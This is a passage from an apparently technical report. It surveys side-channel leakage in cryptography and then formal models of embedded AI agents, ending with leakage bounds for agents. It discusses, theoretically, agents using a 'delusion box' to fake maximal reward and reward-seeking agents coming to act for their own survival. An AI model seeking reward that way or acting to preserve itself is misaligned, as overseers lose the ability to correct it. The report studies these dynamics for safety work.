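Longo Galea, Martin and colleagues broke it the following year in *Simulatable Leakage* (2014). A chip that handles a value at one moment usually handles the same value, or something calculated from it, shortly afterwards, so the power readings at those moments are correlated across many traces. In the fake traces, this correlation drops where the two halves join, because the halves come from different encryptions. Longo Galea and colleagues detected the drop on an 8-bit microcontroller, a 32-bit ARM processor and a chip with dedicated AES circuits, without needing the messages or the ciphertexts.

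Their attack doesn't involve guessing a key, so the attacker can pool traces made with different keys. This undermines the limit of two encryptions per key, because a generator that changes its key every round still gives the attacker two more useful traces per round. Longo Galea and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter game in which the attacker sees q encryptions under each of p keys.

Extra noise only delays the attack. By their formula, if the noise has ten times the variance of the signal, the correlation falls to 1/11 of its noise-free value. An attacker then needs roughly 121 times as many traces, and a generator that runs for long enough will produce them.

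Two repairs failed on real chips. In one, the simulator calculated a round key that would turn the state at the end of the first half into the state at the start of the second. This made the data consistent where the halves joined, but not the round keys, and the correlation test on the 8-bit chip detected the inconsistency. In the other, the simulator cut the trace at AES's lookup table, whose input and output are almost uncorrelated. This worked perfectly in a software emulator but failed on the real 8-bit chip, which leaked each value over several clock cycles. On the AES chip, an exhaustive search of a whole round found no safe place to cut.

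A third simulator withstands the correlation attack by design, but only for a cipher that encrypts twice with independent keys. It searches for a pair of keys that lead from x to y and runs the device with them, so the trace has no join for the attack to detect. The search takes about 2⁶⁵ encryptions for each trace. Longo Galea and colleagues point out that the proof only requires the simulator to exist. But the slower the simulator is, the less running time the theorem allows the attackers it covers, and this simulator is too slow for any laboratory to play the game with it.

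More than a decade after the original proposal, Deprez, Momin and Standaert repeated the attack on two programmable chips of different generations (*Simulatable Leakage, Revisited*). It succeeded easily on both. Lowering the clock speed helped only marginally, and they expect smaller transistors to strengthen the links between neighbouring operations. They think nobody has found a significantly better assumption for this kind of proof.

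Deprez and colleagues suggest a hybrid. Running the device on the right message with a random key gives a convincing fake trace for every cycle except the last, when the ciphertext appears. For that cycle, they rely on theorems showing that a simulator can fake noisy leakage if it receives some bits of bounded leakage. They redesigned an AES circuit so that its last cycle would depend mostly on the ciphertext, which is public. A middle cycle carried about 4 times as much information as the last one on one of their chips, and about 3.5 times as much on the other. The redesigned circuit takes up 150% more area.

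The hybrid needs much less bounded leakage than simulating the whole trace would. But the theorems assume perfect knowledge of how the chip's leakage is distributed, and they prove only that a simulator for the last cycle exists. Nobody can build that simulator and test it in the q-sim game, although simulatable leakage was proposed to make such tests possible.

### Two decades of constant-time programming

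Timing is easier to control than power, because programmers can choose which instructions a program runs. The main defence against attacks like Kocher's is constant-time code, whose running time does not depend on secrets. Programmers have used the term "constant-time" to mean several things. *SoK* (Brumley, 2026) compares five models, each of which makes a different assumption about what the attacker can observe.

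| Model | What the attacker sees | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Program counter, 2004–2005 | The sequence of instructions | Attacks that time the data cache |
| Traditional, 2004–2006 | Every address in memory that the program uses, for instructions and data | Compilers, and instructions whose duration depends on their inputs |
| Intel scatter-gather, 2005 | The same addresses, but only to the nearest cache line, a short block of memory | Timing differences within a cache line |
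| OpenSSL policy, 2019 | What a remote attacker can measure | Excludes attackers on the same machine |
| BoringSSL, 2025 | The same as in the traditional model, but only for secrets of fixed length | A leak when loading short keys |

The program counter model suited smart cards, where every memory lookup took the same time. On a processor with a cache, which keeps recently used data in faster memory, some lookups are faster than others. A program that uses a secret to choose a table entry can therefore reveal the secret through its running time. The traditional model rules out such lookups as well as any branch that depends on a secret.

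Intel relaxed this rule to make RSA faster. It spread a table across memory so that every lookup touched the same cache lines, and a secret determined only the position within each line. Three of the papers behind the traditional model had warned against this. An attack called CacheBleed later recovered RSA keys by measuring delays caused by conflicts within the cache lines. Intel had contributed the vulnerable code to OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, as a defence against an earlier timing attack.

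Even programmers who follow the traditional rules don't control what the compiler does with their code. In 2016 researchers showed that a Microsoft compiler had inserted a branch into constant-time code for Curve25519, a common form of public-key cryptography, which let an attacker recover the whole private key. In 2024 a flaw called Clangover was found in the reference code for ML-KEM, the standardised version of the Kyber encryption scheme. The programmers had written a constant-time assignment, and the Clang compiler turned it into a branch on secret data. Tools that check source code missed the branch because it existed only in the compiled code.

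KyberSlash arose from code in many versions of Kyber, including its designers' own, that divides secret-dependent numbers by a small public constant. The programmers expected the compiler to replace the division with multiplications or shifts. Some compilers left the division instruction in place, and on many processors the time it takes depends on the numbers involved. Brumley mentions a 2026 report of the same problem in another library.

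Evaluators have to test the compiled program to catch such faults. A tool called dudect times the program on two kinds of input and looks for a statistical difference. It can detect leaks that nobody anticipated but can't locate them. TIMECOP marks the secrets in memory and reports any branch or address that depends on them, which points evaluators to the faulty instruction.

Brumley's own discovery concerns how a program loads its private key, before any cryptography takes place. The standard for the P-384 elliptic curve requires every private key to occupy 48 bytes, with leading zeros if the number is small. OpenSSL and BoringSSL, Google's counterpart, also accept keys without these zeros, and they load shorter keys faster.

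On average, one timing revealed 0.003 bits about the key's length in OpenSSL and 0.61 bits in BoringSSL. About one random key in 256 is short. To conclude that a particular key is probably short, an attacker needs about 1,000 timings of OpenSSL but only ten of BoringSSL, even though BoringSSL is designed to resist stronger attackers. When Brumley made BoringSSL load a full-length dummy key at the same time and wait for both to finish, the number of timings needed rose to about 100,000. The BoringSSL team acknowledged the leak but left the code unchanged. The team didn't know what would happen if it rejected short keys, and its constant-time rule covers only inputs of fixed length.

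This leak is small and fixed in size. More timings make the attacker more certain of the key's length but reveal nothing else. The guessing argument, which Brumley does not apply here, implies that a leak with 48 possible values can multiply an attacker's chance of finding the key by at most 48. He knows of no exploit and thinks the leak has little practical relevance. That weakens his claim that attackers have eventually exploited every relaxation of the traditional model, though Intel's case supports it well.

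### When shares do not leak separately

Masking proofs usually assume that each share of a secret leaks independently. Chips can violate this assumption even when the algorithm is correct. Suppose a secret bit is split into two shares, and a program loads the second share into a register that still holds the first. The power consumption depends on whether the register's contents change, which happens exactly when the shares differ and the secret is therefore 1. A single measurement can reveal the secret, although no instruction combined the shares.

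A probing proof covers an attacker who reads up to a fixed number of values. If one measurement can depend on two values, a design that withstands t needles is only guaranteed to withstand t/2 such measurements, rounded down. A two-share design withstands one needle, so it has no guarantee against even one of these measurements. Signals that reach a logic gate at slightly different times cause similar problems, because the gate's output may briefly depend on a combination of shares before it settles. Engineers also call this a glitch, although nobody has tampered with the chip.

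Noise can also affect several shares at once. In the earlier example, splitting a bit into two shares reduced the attacker's correlation with the secret from 0.1 to 0.01, but only because the errors in the two readings were independent. If both readings are always wrong together, the errors cancel when the attacker XORs the readings, and the result is always right. Even if the readings share their errors in only one measurement in ten, the correlation is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109. The attacker then does slightly better than against an unmasked bit. (These figures are invented to show the size of the effect, not measured on a chip.)

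Deprez and colleagues say it is well known that neighbouring samples are not independent in either signal or noise, and they measured correlations between clock cycles that fit this. Designers now usually allow for glitches and overwritten registers, which makes their designs somewhat slower or larger. Proofs that allow for noise common to several shares are still an open problem, and Deprez and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Belaïd, Cassiers and others on this point. Evaluators often tolerate a small violation of the assumptions if the best known attacks can't exploit it.

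Another approach is to measure how a particular chip combines values and put the results into the model. In *Verifiable Side-Channel Security*, Gourjon (2024) wrote such a model for two microcontrollers based on the Arm Cortex-M0+ processor and built a tool that checks masked programs against it. He used the tool on part of the small cipher Present, then took measurements on the chips, which suggested that the tool reliably predicts practical security if the model is good enough.

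To avoid relying on a model that may be incomplete, Gourjon also proposed contracts between hardware and software. A contract describes everything that the gates of a processor can leak, and a program checks the processor's design against it. Software that is secure under the contract is secure on every processor that complies, and the manufacturer doesn't have to disclose the design. The guarantee covers leakage caused by each gate, but leakage from electrical coupling between neighbouring wires, which caused attempts to build a leakage simulator to fail, still has to be measured on the finished chip.

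### Which assumptions a laboratory can check

Simulatable leakage failed quickly because its inventors had made it easy to test, and the failure drew attention to correlations within a trace that their analysis had missed. The limit on the length of the leakage is false for almost any power trace, but researchers still use it because it makes proofs possible. No test has settled whether the pseudoentropy condition holds, because nobody knows how to measure pseudoentropy well. Anyone who proposes a leakage bound for an AI agent will likewise have to say how to measure the leakage and what result would show that the bound is wrong.

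Pereira and colleagues recommend assumptions that laboratories can already test. The weakest is that the leakage is hard to invert, so the key remains hard to guess after someone has observed the device. Evaluators test this whenever they try to extract a key. A successful extraction refutes the assumption, but evaluators can't prove that no better attack exists. However, the known proofs that encryption is secure under this assumption also need an idealised cipher that the leakage function can't run.

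Protecting messages from forgery is easier. A device can compute a short digest of the message with a public hash function, encrypt the digest with a secret key, and attach the result to the message as a tag. Only the encryption of the digest needs strong protection, and everything else can leak completely.

However, if the receiver's device checks a tag by computing the correct one and comparing the two, the comparison may leak the correct tag to a forger. Pereira and colleagues instead have the device decrypt the received tag and compare the result with the message's digest. The forger already knows the digest, and a wrong tag decrypts to a value that is useless for forging. This design needs one well-protected component whose output stays unpredictable despite its leakage, and a laboratory can test the component by trying to recover its key.

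Pereira and colleagues concluded in 2023 that no physical assumption for secrecy was both theoretically sound and relevant in practice. An encryption device has to handle the message, so its leakage can reveal the message even if the key is safe.

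## Which models of embedded agents already let the environment see or change the agent?

Micali and Reyzin's pair (L, A) can describe an agent as well as a device. The abstract machine A becomes the program that chooses actions, and its configuration includes its memory, code and random numbers. The leakage function L returns whatever the environment learns about this configuration beyond the actions themselves. An environment can also alter an agent, so the description needs a third part that states what the environment can write other than through ordinary percepts. Theorists of embedded agents use different terms, but we can compare their models by what each lets the environment learn about the agent or change in it.

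### AIXI and Newcomb's problem

In AIXI's framework, an environment is a function that takes the history and the agent's latest action and returns probabilities for the next percept. It receives no other information about the agent, so L is constant, and it cannot write anything. Within these limits, AIXI is Bayes-optimal, meaning no policy has a higher expected reward under AIXI's prior.

This framework excludes predictors that read the agent. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A predictor puts $1,000,000 in an opaque box if it expects the player to take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. The player then takes either the opaque box alone or both it and a transparent box containing $1,000. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (Hoang, 2020) studies a version in which the predictor estimates the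 probability that the player will take only the opaque box, then puts the money in it with that probability.

Suppose this predictor can read the player's program, which takes one box with probability p. The player's expected winnings are then 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p) dollars, so always taking one box earns $1,000,000 and always taking both earns $1,000. Yet for any fixed p, the contents of the opaque box don't depend on what the player now does, so taking both boxes always adds $1,000.

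AIXI's environment cannot behave like this predictor. The reward for an action may depend on the action and the history, but it has to be the same whether AIXI was almost certain to choose that action or almost certain not to. AIXI can consider an environment that fills the box before the action, in which case taking both boxes is better. It can also consider one that waits for the action and then fills the box accordingly, in which case taking one is better. If the predictor is perfect and the player never randomises, the second environment gives the right rewards for the wrong reason. Neither environment responds to a change in p. (The arithmetic and this comparison are additions to Hoang's argument.)

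Hoang also proves that a predictor who knows the probabilities a player assigns to their own choices can defeat any decision procedure. The player must choose one of n boxes, and the predictor puts a prize in the first box that the player expects to choose with probability at most 1/n. At least one such box must exist. With ten boxes, the player therefore expects to choose an empty box with probability at least 90%, even though they can work out where the prize is. The theorem does not cover AIXI, but only because nothing in the environment can use AIXI's uncertainty about its own action.

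### Joint AIXI

The most direct way to embed AIXI in its environment is to require its hypotheses to explain its actions as well as its percepts. Hutter suggested this in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, and Wyeth and Hutter analysed the resulting agent, joint AIXI, in 2025.

An ordinary AIXI hypothesis takes the agent's actions as given and produces only percepts, whereas a joint hypothesis produces the whole sequence of actions and percepts, so the agent's own behaviour becomes evidence about the world. Suppose two hypotheses have predicted every percept equally well, but one gave the agent's latest action a probability of 0.9 and the other gave it 0.1. AIXI's relative confidence in the two stays the same, while Joint AIXI's confidence in the first relative to the second increases ninefold.

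AIXI is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so none of them correctly describes how it chooses its actions. Wyeth and Hutter therefore assume the worst and let an adversary choose the actions, then test whether joint AIXI's beliefs can learn a very simple environment. In this environment, each action is a 0 or a 1 and the reward is always a copy of the action.

Ordinary AIXI learns to predict the rewards in this environment. Suppose its prior gives the copying rule a weight of 1/1,000. The rule predicts every reward with certainty, so the probability that AIXI assigns to the whole reward sequence never falls below 1/1,000. That probability is the product of the probabilities AIXI assigns to each reward in turn, and an infinite product of probabilities can stay at or above 1/1,000 only if they approach 1.

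Joint AIXI has no such floor. Wyeth and Hutter use an earlier result on sequence prediction to show that, for some series of actions, the probability joint AIXI assigns to the copied rewards tends to zero. A joint hypothesis that contains the copying rule also has to predict the actions, and it loses weight when it predicts them badly. No computer program could generate such a series of actions, but the result is still surprising because a person would notice the copying within a few rounds.

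Normalising the joint distribution fixes part of the problem. Some of the programs behind the distribution stop producing output, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1. Normalisation divides each probability by their sum, so probabilities of 0.6 for a 1 and 0.2 for a 0 become 0.75 and 0.25. With this change, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the correct next percept tends to 1 in every deterministic environment that fits AIXI's framework and never stops producing percepts, even if an adversary chooses the actions.

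Wyeth and Hutter think this result is unlikely to extend to environments with randomness, but they leave the question open. It is also unknown whether the unnormalised version fails in practice, because joint AIXI might never choose the harmful actions. Both results concern prediction, and an agent that accurately predicts the consequences of what it does can still choose badly if it never tries the better action.

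Joint AIXI changes the agent's beliefs about its connection to the world so that they allow for leakage. However, the environments in these theorems still receive only the agent's actions, so no leakage occurs in them.

### Agents that fit inside their own hypotheses

Giving AIXI more powerful hypotheses is not enough to let it model itself, because an agent that reasons about them becomes more powerful too. A program also cannot always find out what it is about to do, because it could then do the opposite.

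Reflective oracles, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced in 2015, avoid this contradiction by randomising. A program may ask the oracle whether some program, possibly itself, will output 1 with a probability above a given threshold. The oracle has to answer correctly, except that it may answer at random when the probability equals the threshold. Suppose a program asks whether it will output 1 with a probability above 1/2, and then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. If the oracle always answered yes or always answered no, it would be wrong. But if it answers by a fair coin flip, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 1/2, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

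Researchers used such an oracle to solve the "grain of truth" problem from game theory. A player who learns by Bayes' rule can learn to predict the other players if its prior gives positive probability to what they actually do. The problem is to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best strategies for players who hold beliefs about that set. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) constructs such a set from programs with access to a reflective oracle. Unlike AIXI, an agent of this kind can have accurate beliefs about an environment that contains other agents as powerful as itself.

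*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) completed and corrected the solution. It proved that players who know the rules of an infinitely repeated game eventually play an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could gain more than ε by switching strategy. Players who don't know the rules also eventually do so if they repeatedly pick a hypothesis at random, according to its current probability, and act as if it were true. A computer can approximate all of this arbitrarily well, but nobody can tell how close a given approximation is.

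In terms of leakage, the oracle lets the environment learn the probability of each of the agent's actions, but not the result of a coin flip the agent has yet to make. All the players must share the same oracle, since its answers determine what they believe about one another.

The optimality theorems still hold despite this leak, but they define the best action only by comparing actions within a fixed environment. An environment in this class can contain a Newcomb predictor who asks the oracle how the agent's program will act, and everything the predictor knows about the program is then part of that fixed environment. If the predictor decides whether to fill the opaque box before the agent chooses, the best action is to take both boxes. The predictor foresees this and leaves the box empty, so the agent gets $1,000 while behaving optimally. (This application to Newcomb's problem is this report's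 own, based on the definitions.) Leakage-tolerant protocols have a similar limit, since they are secure only in comparison with an ideal system that also leaks.

Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent and possibly underrated approach to embeddedness. Their main reservation is that it still has unlimited computing power, which makes it unclear what the model implies about an agent that improves itself.

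Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It picks the best next action given its prediction of how it will act afterwards, rather than planning many steps ahead. Suppose going left gives a reward of 6 at once, while going right leads to a second choice between 10 and nothing. AIXI assumes it will choose the 10, so it goes right. If Self-AIXI expects to take the 10 only half the time, it values going right at 5 and goes left. It may then never reach the second choice or discover that it would have taken the 10.

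The original optimality proof ruled out such failures with special assumptions. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, dropped those assumptions for a version of Self-AIXI that occasionally acts at random, and proved that its expected reward eventually comes within ε of the best possible. Their proof still needs a grain of truth, which a reflective oracle can provide. They also note that no deterministic agent, including AIXI, can satisfy the strongest form of this guarantee for any ε below 1/4.

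Self-AIXI treats its own policy and its environment as independent, so learning about one reveals nothing about the other. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* drops this assumption. Its agents consider whole universes, each describing the agent and its environment together. The prior gives more weight to universes with short descriptions, and a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents. The agent therefore starts out inclined to expect others to resemble it.

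The difference matters when an agent plays against a copy of itself. Suppose each player in a prisoner's dilemma can cooperate by paying 1 to give the other 3, and an agent expects the other player to make the same choice as itself with probability q. If the agent takes its own choice as evidence about the other's, it expects 3q − 1 from cooperating and 3(1 − q) from defecting, so it cooperates when q is at least 2/3. An agent that counts only the consequences it causes will defect even against an exact copy, because its choice does not change what the copy does.

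The paper proves that its agents converge to an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium if their beliefs contain a grain of truth. In this equilibrium, each agent does almost as well as it could according to its own beliefs. Some of those beliefs are about what would have accompanied choices the agent never makes, and experience may not correct these.

If two agents are copies of the same model, one can predict the other without receiving any signal from it, because each can learn about its opponent by examining itself. This is hard to reconcile with the axiom that only computation leaks, because the information used for the prediction was available before either agent began to compute its move.

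### Environments that write to memory and code

In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (2011), Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring let the environment read the agent's description but not change it. In a companion paper they let it change the agent's code, and a year later they studied what happens when it can change only the agent's memory.

In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring start with a deterministic agent whose record of past actions and observations is held in the environment. The agent can detect a forgery only by checking whether it would have taken each recorded action, given the observations recorded before it. If it would not have, something has altered the record.

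This check misses some changes. Suppose the environment interacts with the agent honestly for ten steps, then deletes the last five and changes the observation in what is now the final entry. No recorded action comes after the changed observation, so every recorded action is still one the agent would have taken. The environment can repeat this forever, and the number of undetected changes grows in proportion to time. The environment can also use the deleted steps to learn things that the agent no longer knows it revealed.

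A reliable clock would expose the missing steps, but Orseau and Ring argue that a reward-seeking agent could still be fooled any number of times. In some environments, its behaviour eventually becomes predictable to a program, and the environment can then write a complete false history containing the actions the agent would have taken. They think a knowledge-seeking agent would be much harder to fool because its actions remain unpredictable, though they acknowledge a gap in this argument. Reading and writing are linked in this model, because an environment must predict the agent to forge its memories convincingly.

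Their clearest theorem concerns deterministic agents. The environment works as follows:

1. It resets the agent to the same memory state after each of the first two steps, and notes the action that the agent takes in the second step.
2. From then on, if the agent repeats that action, the environment gives no reward and resets the memory to the same state again.
3. If the agent does anything else, it receives a reward of 1.

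A deterministic agent always does the same thing in the same memory state, so it repeats the noted action and earns nothing, forever. An agent that picks every action at random earns 1 whenever its choice differs from the noted action. With two actions, its average reward is 1/2. With ten actions, the construction gives an average of 9/10. (The printed proof gives the average as one divided by the number of actions, which is correct only when there are two.)

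An agent whose memory nobody could reset would easily escape by trying something else. The random agent escapes without a memory because each choice depends on a coin flip that had not yet happened when the environment observed the agent. Refreshing a leaky key requires new random numbers for much the same reason. Orseau and Ring leave the agent's program intact here, so the environment cannot change at least one component of the agent. Non-malleable codes also require such a component.

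In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau let the environment read and write the agent's code as well, although a separate machine with unlimited computing power still runs it. They also give the agent a "delusion box", which alters its observations before they reach it. A reward-seeking agent can use the box to get the maximum reward of 1 at every step. If it expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, it will start using the box by the time it thinks the box is more than two-thirds likely to exist.

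Such an agent has little left to gain from the world, but it can still lose its code. Ring and Orseau consider a special case in which the environment may replace the agent with a "simpleton" that always receives a reward of 0. The best reward-seeking agent then receives a reward of 1 exactly when its code is intact, so it behaves like an agent whose only aim is to survive. Ring and Orseau acknowledge that most of their results are informal arguments, and this one covers an agent that already knows its environment. But the result indicates how tampering can change what an agent does without changing the definition of its goal.

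An agent may also rewrite itself. According to *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016), this ability is harmless if the agent foresees the consequences of a change and judges the future by its current goals. That protects the agent against its own mistakes about its goals, but not against changes made by somebody else.

The last stage removes the separate machine. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) proposes a model in which the environment stores the agent, can change any part of it, and carries out all of its computations. The designers choose only an initial program of limited length. The best agent is the initial program that leads to the highest expected value, given how the environment will run and change it.

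Their illustration uses a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change by the same simple rules. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a pattern called its "heart", and it scores a point for every step the heart survives. Moving patterns from elsewhere on the grid may collide with the agent. After the first step, no boundary separates the agent from the rest of the grid, so it could drift away from its original cells or blend into its surroundings.

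An environment that contains the agent's code can base rewards on which agent is running. For every agent, there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. No reward-seeking agent can therefore do as well as all the others in every environment, even in the long run.

Wyeth and Hutter are not convinced that Orseau and Ring's model is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. The comparison with cryptography supports their objection. Micali and Reyzin also allowed a leakage function that reveals everything, but they proved theorems only about machines with some protected component. Orseau and Ring define the best agent without requiring a protected component, so almost everything about it depends on the world's probability distribution, which they admit they know very little about.

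Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, point out that a space-time embedded agent has to regard its own future versions as part of the environment. AIXI assumes that its later selves will maximise reward, whereas this agent would have to convince itself of that, and self-reference limits how far it can reason about its successors. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) models the agent as an automaton that the environment simulates, but keeps a boundary between them by designating the agent's inputs, outputs and internal state. The paper proves that the size of the internal state space limits what the agent can remember and compute. By the same reasoning, an agent with N possible internal states can leak at most log₂ N bits about its current state, although that limit would be enormous for any modern AI system.

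### When a leak makes the agent better off

Leakage from a cryptographic device can only help the attacker, but an agent may gain when others can see what it intends to do. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) defines a translucent player as one who believes that others may see a change in the player's strategy and may then change their own.

In their example, two firms must each decide whether to sue the other. Suing brings a firm a small reward r, and being sued costs it a large penalty p. In the usual analysis each firm sues, because suing is worth r more whatever the other does. But each firm has to discuss its plan with its board, and the decision leaks with probability ε. Each believes that the other will sue in response if it finds out.

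If r = $1 million, p = $20 million and ε = 0.1, a firm that expects peace gets 0 by staying peaceful. If it decides to sue, it gains $1 million for certain but has a 10% chance of losing $20 million. That is an expected loss of $1 million, so it does not sue. Peace is better whenever pε is greater than r, which here means a leak probability above 5%. If the boards never leaked, both firms would be worse off, since each would sue and lose $19 million.

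*Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2014) extends the calculation to players who are unsure whether the other side will cooperate. Each player can give up c to give the other b. A player believes that the other will cooperate with probability β, and that with probability α the other would notice a decision to defect and then defect too. Cooperating is worth βb − c and defecting is worth (1 − α)βb, so cooperating is at least as good whenever αβb ≥ c.

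With b = 3, c = 1 and β = 0.8, cooperating is worth 2.4 − 1 = 1.4. If α is 0.5, defecting is worth 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.2, so the player cooperates. If α is 0.25, defecting is worth 1.8, so the player defects. To cooperate, the player has to be visible enough and expect enough cooperation to have something to lose. Capraro and Halpern use this to explain why people in experiments cooperate more when the benefit is larger or the cost smaller. Nothing actually leaks in most of these experiments, because they are anonymous, but Capraro and Halpern suggest that people bring their expectations from everyday life.

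These models represent a leak through each player's beliefs about what everyone would end up doing if that player switched strategies. Halpern and Pass considered modelling the leaks themselves but decided against it. They would have needed to specify a probability distribution over leaked signals, and a player who responded to a leak might leak the response, and so on indefinitely. It is also unclear what a player intends to do if they may change their mind on learning the other side's plan.

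The main theorem describes which strategies remain reasonable when everyone is rational, each player believes the others would stay rational even if that player switched strategies, and so on. A player can rule out a strategy only if its best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of some other strategy. This process then repeats with the remaining strategies. In the example, staying peaceful yields 0 at best, while suing could yield −19, so peace survives. Ordinary game theory rules out peace immediately. The theorem holds for almost any belief about what leaks, so it leaves many outcomes open.

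Some theorists go further and let players read each other's programs. Halpern and Pass cite work by Tennenholtz and by Kalai and colleagues, who showed that players can then sustain any outcome that gives each of them at least what they could secure alone. Full transparency can therefore support cooperation that secrecy would prevent, because the programs respond to one another. But Hoang's predictor could use the same access to keep the prize away from the player. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) treats being predicted by other agents as a problem and proposes a self-modelling design to avoid it. A low leakage bound therefore helps an agent in some games and harms it in others.

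### What the models leave unbounded

None of these models combines a limit λ on how many bits the environment may get about the agent's internal state with a proof of how much of a guarantee remains. AIXI's environment gets no such information, a reflective oracle answers any question about a program's action probabilities, and a fully embedded agent has no protected part. Translucency comes closest to measuring leakage, but ε and α are the probabilities that somebody notices a change of plan, not numbers of bits. None of the models uses a simulator to show that the leaked information is useless. The table compares what each model allows and what has been established about it.

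| Model | Abstract agent | What the environment can read | What it can write | What holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Reward maximiser with computable hypotheses | Actions only | Nothing | Highest expected reward under its prior |
| Joint AIXI | AIXI whose hypotheses also explain its actions | Actions only | Nothing | Normalised version learns to predict deterministic environments |
| Reflective AIXI | AIXI with a reflective oracle | Probabilities of actions | Nothing | Agent fits inside its own hypotheses |
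| Self-AIXI | Agent that predicts its own policy | Probabilities of actions, if built on a reflective oracle | Nothing | Nearly optimal in the long run if it explores |
| Embedded Bayesian agents | Agents with beliefs about whole universes | Whatever similar agents can infer from themselves | Nothing | Convergence to nearly best responses to their own beliefs |
| Modifiable memory | Agent with intact code | Actions and memory | Memory | Random choice can beat every deterministic agent |
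| Modifiable code | Agent run by an outside machine | Code and memory | Code and memory | Mostly informal arguments; reward-seeking can become survival |
| Space-time embedding | Initial program of limited length | Everything | Everything | No agent matches all others in every environment |
| Translucent players | Rational player in a game | Changes of strategy, as the player believes | Nothing | Cooperation can be rational |

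## Does a bound on leakage preserve a guarantee about an agent?

To use a leakage bound for an agent, we need a way to count the bits that cross its boundary and a theorem that derives a guarantee from that count. Andrew Critch has proposed a measure that covers both the information that flows from an agent to its environment and the environment's effects on the agent's interior.

### Infiltration and exfiltration

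Critch, in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, defines boundaries for living systems in general and wants the definition to be useful for AI safety. He divides the complete state of the world at each moment into four parts:

- V, the "viscera", is the inside of the system. For an AI agent, this would include its code and memory.
- A, the active boundary, consists of features that the inside mainly controls, such as actions.
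- P, the passive boundary, consists of features that the environment mainly controls, such as percepts.
- E, the environment, is everything else.

An ideal agent's next internal state and action depend on E only through P. Critch measures how far a real system departs from this. In the definitions below, a prime marks the value at the next moment:

- Infiltration is I(V′, A′; E | V, A, P).
- Exfiltration is I(P′, E′; V | A, P, E).

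The conditional mutual information I(X; Y | Z) is the average number of bits that Y reveals about X to somebody who already knows Z. Ordinary actions don't count as exfiltration, because A is among the things already known. Exfiltration occurs if an agent's power consumption reveals its plan, but not if the agent announces the plan. Critch then combines the values for different moments, for example by taking their average or maximum.

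In Critch's terms, a decision rule takes V, A and P and gives probabilities for V′ and A′. He shows that if a decision rule describes a system perfectly at every moment, infiltration must be zero. One of the error measures he suggests is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between two probability distributions, taken under the first distribution. If we measure a rule's error by its average KL divergence from the system's true behaviour, the smallest error any rule can achieve at a given moment equals the infiltration at that moment. This follows from a standard identity in information theory, which Critch does not use. Infiltration therefore measures part of the abstraction gap in bits.

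But mutual information is Shannon information, so it can be small even when a rare disaster is possible, as it was for leaked keys. Suppose the environment has a one-in-a-million chance at each step of overwriting an agent's 1,000-bit goal with its own random bits. Infiltration is about 1,000 × 0.000001 = 0.001 bits per step, but over a million steps the agent has a 63% chance of losing its goal. Taking the maximum over time doesn't help, because the value for each moment is already an average over possible histories.

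*An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (2022) describes an alternative measure by Geoffrey Smith, min-entropy leakage, the logarithm of the factor by which an observation raises the chance of guessing a secret. In the example, someone who observes the agent's goal can guess the environment's 1,000 bits with a probability of about one in a million, compared with 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ without observing it. By Smith's measure, about 980 bits cross the boundary.

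Infiltration also depends on which histories are likely. If nobody attacks an agent, its infiltration may be zero even though anyone could rewrite its memory. A cryptographic leakage bound must hold against every attacker the model allows, so a similar bound for agents would have to hold in the worst environment in some class, not just the expected one.

### The guessing argument for agents

Cryptographers can bound the harm of a short leak by considering an attacker who guesses the leaked bits. The following version for agents is this report's own derivation.

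Consider an environment with a hidden state, such as the code to a lock, and a class of policies that cannot see it. Suppose every policy in the class causes a disaster with probability at most p. Now suppose an agent with policy π receives λ leaked bits about the hidden state. For each possible leak s, let πₛ be the policy that ignores the real leak and acts as π would after receiving s.

Whenever π receives s and causes a disaster, πₛ would have caused the same disaster in the same circumstances. If the class contains πₛ, the probability that π receives s and causes a disaster is therefore at most p. There are 2^λ possible leaks, so the probability that π causes a disaster is at most 2^λ·p. If the bits arrive one at a time, s lists them in order and the argument still works, even when later bits depend on what the agent has done.

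With p at one in a billion, ten leaked bits raise the limit on the probability of disaster to about one in a million, and 20 bits raise it to about one in a thousand. At 30 bits the limit exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. No general argument can give a lower limit, because some environments reach this one. Suppose the only way to cause the disaster is to enter a 30-bit code, and the agent has one try. An agent that knows none of the bits has about a one in a billion chance of succeeding, and knowing ten of them raises the chance to about one in a million.

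The cryptographers' argument applies unchanged to information that leaks out of the agent. Suppose outsiders who see only the agent's actions can trick it into causing a disaster with probability at most p. If they also learn λ bits about its internal state, that limit rises to 2^λ·p. The argument also works for the expected size of a harm, provided the harm is never negative.

In either direction, the safety margin is log₂(1/p) bits for the whole period the guarantee covers, so an agent that leaks one bit a day uses up a one-in-a-billion guarantee in 30 days.

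### When the guarantee covers only one policy

Most theorems about agents concern one optimal policy, or a few nearly optimal ones. The guessing argument fails for these theorems because they do not cover the policies πₛ, which act on a guess about the hidden state and may do very badly when the guess is wrong.

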